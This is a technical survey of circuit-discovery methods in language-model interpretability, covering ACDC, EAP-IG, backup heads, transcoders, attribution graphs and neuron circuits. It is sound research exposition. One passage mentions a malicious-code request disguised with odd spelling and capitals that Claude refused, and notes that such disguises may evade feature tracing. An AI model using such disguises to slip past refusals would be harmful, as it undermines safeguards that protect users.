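The researcher chooses the threshold τ. A higher one gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On other tasks, its success depended heavily on the choice of metric and corrupted prompts.

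The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the circuit it finds. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC discards the edge it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the second because it has become essential. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the other edge instead, and the two circuits would score equally well.

Testing every edge also takes a lot of computing. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the effects from a gradient, as the attribution scores for features do. For an edge from component u to component v, its score is

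(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss that rises as the behaviour weakens, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. Scoring every edge takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

A gradient can be zero even where a large change would matter. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) therefore average it over several blends of the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. If x and x′ are the lists of numbers that the model looks up for the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, the new score, EAP-IG, is

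(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5. For example, suppose the loss is 0 when some activation is at least 1, and rises linearly to 1 as the activation falls from 1 to 0. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching raises the loss by 1. The slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0. If the blends put the activation at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slope is −1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, for an average of −0.2. Multiplying this by the activation's change of −3 gives a score of 0.6, which is below the true effect of 1 but high enough that the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

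Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits built from actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could overlap heavily with one found by hand and still not be faithful. This can happen because leaving out a single essential edge can break an otherwise correct circuit.

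*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Its largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of the models researchers usually study with automated methods. Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, and interpreting the circuits is the harder problem.

### Parts that compensate for each other

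When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads that normally do little of the copying took it over. A test that removes only one of these two groups therefore makes that group look unimportant.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to GPT-2.

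Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of heads already known to matter. In simplified form, the score of a head u, given that known set S, is

(damage from removing u after S) − (damage from removing u alone)

Suppose a model answers correctly as long as either a name mover or its backup is working, and the logit difference drops from 3 to 0 when both are removed. Removing the backup alone has no effect, but removing it after the name mover lowers the logit difference by 3, so its score is 3. Removing an irrelevant head has no effect either way, so its score is 0. Gong and colleagues prove that the backup and the irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. No method that relies only on those measurements,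 including EAP-IG, can then tell a dormant backup from a head that does nothing.

On the indirect object task, their method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to damage. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit roughly halved the circuit's mismatch with the model, from 0.47 to 0.24.

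The method also needs a reliable list of primary components to remove. Researchers have one for the indirect object task because they spent years studying it, but they have no comparable list for fear or refusal.

It is also unclear how much of this compensation comes from other parts taking over the work of the removed ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 3 points to the logit difference and another head always subtracts a third of whatever they add. Removing the name movers takes away 3 points but also ends the subtraction of 1, so the logit difference falls by only 2, even though no head has taken over the copying.

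This matters for a claim about pathways because a backup is a second route that a complete account has to include, whereas a counterweight only makes the first route look weaker than it is. Gong and colleagues show that, after the name movers are removed, freezing the heads they selected at their original activations sharply lowers the score. That result fits both explanations, because a frozen counterweight would keep subtracting as much as before. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence for true backups, since they saw new heads contributing to the right answer after the name movers were removed.

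### Circuits for different tasks

Li and Subramani tested how specific circuits are to their tasks by comparing the circuits for six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, answering questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering easy and hard sets of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to select the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole components and once with individual neurons.

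| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like neuron circuits.

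Part of the overlap between component circuits comes from the way Li and Subramani built them. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so a circuit containing a tenth of them has about 23. In the Gemma models, well over 90 per cent of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 of those. Two circuits of that size will almost inevitably share most of their components, whatever the tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a second method, relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the model, selected more attention heads and still produced a gap of only 5.4 points.

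The few parts that do differ may handle what is specific to each task. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating only the parts that belonged to one circuit of a pair. For addition, this removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so those parts were fairly specific. For each of the other five tasks, the ablation hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

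The choice of method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and relevance patching produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 parts, the two methods' circuits for one task would share seven or eight parts, and EAP-IG's circuits for two tasks would share about 14. A list of components labelled "the addition circuit" may therefore depend more on the method used to find it than on how the model does addition.

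Models may still have task-specific mechanisms despite these results, because one MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different ones. Li and Subramani also point out that reuse may be how a model generalises, since the same lookup machinery can serve many purposes. But a refusal circuit made of whole components could easily consist of general-purpose machinery. Nobody knows whether larger models or longer tasks would show the same trade-off.

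### Different circuits with the same function

Finding one circuit for rare words and a different one for common words may not mean that the model handles them differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested that inference with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D.

The researchers sorted words into four groups by how often they occurred in the training text, and added a mixed group. They drew three sets of words from each group and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between groups, and in the four larger models, those for rarer words were bigger.

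The differences had little to do with word frequency. Even within one group, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges in the 1.4-billion-parameter model appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit from one run worked almost as well on the words from another. Adding edges found only in one group's circuits to a common core improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

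In a test that did not rely on the circuits, they also patched activations from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used words of the same frequency. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the transfer between circuits, because it does not depend on which edges ACDC kept.

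Redundancy is a likely reason for the mismatch. When several edges have the same effect, ACDC has to remove some of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which ones remain. The experiments do not show whether the model contains several complete routes or one route with interchangeable parts. In either case, listing the edges of a single circuit is misleadingly precise.

A common scoring practice hides this problem. Suppose a circuit includes only one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. A strict test keeps that edge and corrupts the other 49, while a looser test keeps all 50. The researchers compared the two tests on a smaller core of edges that appeared in all five groups. The core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test, depending on the model. In the largest model, it rose from about 12 to about 97 per cent, so a researcher who used only the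 looser test would think that those edges explained nearly everything.

Finding no separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. The researchers therefore built a task with two known mechanisms and trained small transformers on it. Each prompt began with a cue that meant the model should either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, while the memorised answers depended on MLP blocks.

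By contrast, the same tests then gave an average overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and only 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect two mechanisms that are this clearly separated. They might still miss a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text, such as two mechanisms that share most of their components.

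The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement and again found different circuits that mostly worked for one another's prompts. Rare words did not tend to produce larger circuits this time, which suggests that the tendency was specific to the copying task.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A single circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and remembering which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than no circuit. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition.

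They then ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of the two. The resulting circuit was still no larger than 5 per cent of the model's edges, but it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both original circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. A reader could not tell from its faithfulness score that it combined two mechanisms.

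A dataset of refused requests could contain a similar mixture. If a model refuses dangerous requests through one mechanism and unanswerable questions through another, a single "refusal circuit" could score well on both kinds of request without separating the two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues looked for such mixtures within ordinary tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and four tasks. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. In one model, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

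The 86 one-way pairs are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a larger circuit may include edges that a smaller one lacks. Copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed a similar asymmetry. In its largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones, even though activations were interchangeable between the two. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence, and they came only from the indirect object and box tasks.

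The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One of Rai and colleagues' four tasks, completing a repeated sequence, is close to the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. A model may use one mechanism for copying, whatever the words, and several for tracking objects in boxes. Researchers have to test this for each behaviour by trying every circuit on every kind of prompt.

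That test requires researchers to know how to divide up the prompts, which is difficult for a behaviour like refusal. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the model's internal activity instead. They calculate EAP-IG scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

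Within a single task, the results were less clear, even though the researchers had given the method the number of variants. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method mostly separated the two variants into different clusters. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

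## Tracing pathways through learned features

Circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, so some researchers build circuits from learned features, which are narrower and easier to name.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, then treated each feature as a part of the model. An SAE never reconstructs an activation x perfectly, so they wrote it as

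x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error term, which they treated as one more part. Leaving it out would have changed the model they were trying to explain.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" used gradients to estimate how much each feature and error term affected the model's choice of verb on pairs of inputs like "The teacher" and "The teachers". It kept those whose estimated effect was above a threshold and scored the connections between them in a similar way. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

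The comparison favours the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error term is a whole list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. The errors accounted for only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, yet removing those in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit with two pathways for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does" had 86 parts, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Most of the model's performance on this task therefore depended on parts outside this interpretable circuit.

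### From autoencoders to transcoders

Pathways are also hard to trace through SAE features. An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but the next MLP block transforms that activation in a way that depends on which of the block's neurons are active. The effect of one SAE feature on another can therefore change from prompt to prompt.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with a second network that imitates the MLP block itself. A transcoder takes the block's input h and predicts its output m:

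z = f(Eh + b)

m̂ = Dz + c

Here f sets most entries of z to zero, so only a few features are active. Each feature reads from the stream along a fixed direction and writes to it along another. If feature s writes along dₛ and a later feature t reads along eₜ, the direct connection between them has strength dₛ · eₜ on every prompt.

Similar features often appear in several layers, which makes the resulting chains long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer j is

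m̂ⱼ = Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ zᵢ, for i = 1 to j

On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with this design and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first replace all of a model's MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder. They tested this on an 18-layer research model, using words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement's top choice matched the original's 50 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in Anthropic's best-known examples, the transcoder had 30 million features but about twice the reconstruction error (21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model).

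The replacement disagrees with the original model too often to be a good guide to it, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference at each layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each earlier token, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale the stream before each block. On that prompt, the corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original. The matching output is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the researchers have added back whatever the replacement was missing.

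With these quantities fixed, the features affect one another linearly. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the effective weight, which adds up the routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and an effective weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature. Its edge has a weight of 2. If a "state" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 3. The feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

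Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge's weight, rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1, and multiply them along each path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence, usually a tenth of all nodes.

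Ameisen and colleagues then group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For example, one supernode contains three features for the word "digital" that respond to different capitalisations and contexts. They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried could handle all the cases.

Finally, researchers change a supernode's activity in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some agreement is expected because, if the graph has a direct edge from A to B and attention stays fixed, suppressing A almost has to affect B as predicted. A better test is whether the effect continues from B to C and then to the output. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

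### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state first or recall a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

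*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed the model's "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer.

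This experiment is weaker evidence that the "Texas" features are necessary, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which does more than remove them. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often has too little effect, probably because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. Redundancy is another difficulty, since *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing single features from cross-layer transcoders usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed.

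In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B with all 50 states. They automatically grouped features by their responses to a few related prompts, then tried to swap every state for every other. They let attention change in response to each swap, which makes the test harder than Anthropic's. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer.

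| Questions about | Swaps tried | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels clearly identify features that affect the model's answer. But a swap counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital features worked, at whatever strength worked best. Changing the capital features can produce the right answer without involving the state. The 72.8 per cent success rate therefore shows that researchers can redirect the model's answer, but not that the model reached it through the state each time.

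Another test compared two groupings of features for the Dallas prompt. A human had sorted 21 features into five groups, while the automatic method sorted 458 into eight. When the groups were used to change the answer to Austin on prompts about other states, the human grouping succeeded for 38 of 49 states and the automatic one for 40. Because two very different sets of features did almost equally well, success on this test cannot show that either is the exact pathway.

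### Planning a rhyme

The rhyming example is closer to an abstract behaviour because it involves a goal that the model has not yet put into words. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have chosen the word earlier and written the line to lead to it.

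"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparison words such as "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose words that led towards "habit" instead.

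In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, similar steering at any other token had no effect. This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe that predicts the rhyme, because it shows that a representation affects both the final word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model does not always plan.

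*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this distinction to define planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit the future word. A model that represents "Austin" on reading "The capital of Texas" does not need backward planning to write "is" next, because "is" would fit any capital.

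They tested for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

Hanna and Ameisen found that transcoder features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Setting features like these to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts the model had got wrong made it much more likely. Boosting random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when all other features were held fixed, so the planned word seems to act partly through intermediate features for choosing an article, which is evidence about the pathway as well as its starting point.

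The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of the 985 couplets and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B differ. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break, and steering there can change the rhyme. Llama has a similar feature for the words themselves, but it does not distinguish this rhyme from others at the line break, and steering there does not change the rhyme. Models can therefore produce the same behaviour by different routes, and a pathway found in Claude may not exist in other models.

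### Objections to attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computes.

A basic objection is that the graph explains a replacement model, not the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch by making the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They reply that a graph only provides hypotheses, which researchers then test in the original model. This is a fair defence of the pathways they have tested, but the rest of the graph remains a guess. The tests are also coarse, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features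 and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest.

Error terms can hide the most important part of a pathway. In one example, Claude refused a malicious-code request disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Better transcoders should help. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, meaning that about 80% of the influence from input to output passes through features rather than error terms. But disguised requests are unlike most training text, so a transcoder may do worst on the prompts that safety researchers care about.

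The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it does not show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is why an attention head attended to that token. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph can trace the answer "B" back to the letter B without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

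Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features. Leaving out normalisation, a head's score for attending from token i to token j is

xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where M is a fixed table of weights. If each activation x is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each token. In the example, one pair might be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is that 100 active features on each token give 10,000 pairs for every head. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach in 2025, but Draye and colleagues' software still freezes attention, and they list attention attribution as an important next step.

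Each graph also covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so even the last step of the pathway varied. Researchers can calculate connections that do not depend on the prompt, but many of the strongest are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Weighting connections by how often both features are active removes many of these, but can hide cases where one feature keeps another inactive. The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

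Comparing graphs across prompts may still be useful even if it doesn't identify a general circuit. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. For behaviours like refusal, comparison may be necessary, because a graph normally leaves out inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To find out why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers had to compare that question with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", where those features stay active.

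### Skipping real steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps in a systematic way. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues argue that its training rewards this. They built a small network by hand, so that they knew its mechanism exactly. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

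e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The resulting graph runs from the inputs to i and omits the intermediate values.

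This matters when someone intervenes on the network. With inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, both e and g are 1, so i is 1. Setting e to 0 after the first layer changes i to 0 in the real network, but according to the transcoder's graph i should stay at 1, because the graph has no path from e to i.

This happens because, once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty that keeps features sparse. In a simplified version of the penalty, two separate features that each write with length 1 incur a total of 2, while one feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers incurs √2, or about 1.41. Absorption in SAEs results from the same kind of reduction in the penalty.

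Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had balanced counts. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because some of the shift is intended: the design is meant to merge repeated copies of a feature into an early one.

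One commenter objected that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Isolating a pathway means finding the method the model uses, so the researchers' standard is the right one. Another commenter had tried penalizing features separately for each layer they write to, and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. If that result holds up, the lower penalty on features that write to several layers cannot be the whole explanation.

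In the Dallas example, a bias towards skipping steps makes it less likely that the "Texas" step is an artefact of the transcoder, and that step also passed the California test. But a transcoder with this bias might add a shortcut like the direct link from Dallas to Austin, so that link needs its own test in the original model.

### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for the features behind a fact by changing that fact in the model. They used MEMIT, a method that edits weights in several layers, to make Gemma-2-2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then drew attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. Features that appeared after the edit were candidates for producing "Rome", and those that disappeared were candidates for producing "Paris". Because the prompt stayed the same, its wording cannot explain the differences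 between the graphs.

The raw comparison was almost useless because, across 500 edits, 94 per cent of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about unedited facts and kept only the nodes that changed more than that, which left 14 per cent.

The analysis used a transcoder that Piotrowski and Hanna had trained on the original model, and the edit made the transcoder less accurate. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Some of the apparent changes may therefore reflect the transcoder's lower accuracy rather than a change in how the model recalls the fact.

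To test the selected features, the researchers returned to the unedited model and changed whole groups of features at once, using 24 edits. Activating the top 5 per cent of features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit. Activating the same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. Suppressing the features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, hardly more than the 41.3 for the influential features. When the researchers filtered out ordinary changes, suppressing the influential features lowered it by 35.3, compared with 24.8 for the features that had disappeared. Comparing graphs therefore helped to find features that could produce a new answer, but not those that supported the model's original one.

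## Tracing pathways through individual neurons

Researchers still have to check a pathway through transcoder features against the original model, because the features belong to a second network. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so a circuit of neurons has no error terms, and researchers can find it without training anything. They had set neurons aside because many fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons at once (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found these obstacles smaller than expected.

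### Where to measure a neuron

In recent models such as Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If x is the input to the MLP block, neuron j has the activation

hⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

where gⱼ and uⱼ are lists of learned weights. SiLU(s) is s × σ(s), and σ(s) rises from 0 to 1 as s grows. SiLU therefore works as a gate that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The block's output is the sum

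m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each neuron always writes along its own direction, wⱼ, and only the amount varies. If the amount is negative, the neuron writes along −wⱼ.

Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with the entries of m, not with the activations h. One active neuron changes nearly all of the 4,096 entries of m in Llama 3.1 8B, so a circuit needs many entries to capture what one neuron does. On the subject–verb agreement prompts of Marks and colleagues, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of m. This may explain much of features' apparent advantage over neurons in the earlier studies.

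### A better attribution score

Even so, circuits of neurons remained somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), the second method in Li and Subramani's comparison. Like other attribution scores, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it simplifies the backward pass by treating the attention patterns, the rescaling denominators and the σ(s) inside SiLU as constants. Attribution graphs also treat the first two as constants.

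SiLU shows why this helps. At s = −1.28, the curve reaches its minimum, so its slope is zero and an ordinary gradient gives the input a score of zero, although the output is −0.28. RelP holds σ(s) fixed at its value there, 0.22, and gives the input a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, equal to the output.

The credit assigned to the two readings that a neuron multiplies also needs correcting. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but an ordinary gradient gives each reading a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so each reading receives 3 and the total is 6.

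RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The circuits for verb agreement reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons. Both scores come from ablations in the original model, so the simplifications affect which neurons the researchers select but not how they test them.

The 200 neurons are still only part of the mechanism. These circuits include only neurons, so the attention heads run normally in every test, and some of them must carry the subject's number to the verb. Like attribution graphs, RelP also leaves out a neuron's effect on where a head attends.

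The method also works without pairs of prompts, which may be the most useful result for abstract behaviours. Arora and colleagues traced circuits from the original sentences alone, comparing each neuron's value with zero instead of with its value in a matching sentence. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives. A researcher could therefore trace a refusal without first writing a harmless request that matches the harmful one in every other way.

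The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers scored the direct effect of each on the others. They needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach a faithfulness of 80 per cent. Tracing a pathway requires the connections as well as the neurons, and a diagram with 100,000 arrows is too large for anyone to read.

### From Dallas to Austin again

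Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 others whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total for the model's five most likely answers. An automatic system had written descriptions of the neurons for an earlier project. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the ones found in Claude.

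| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

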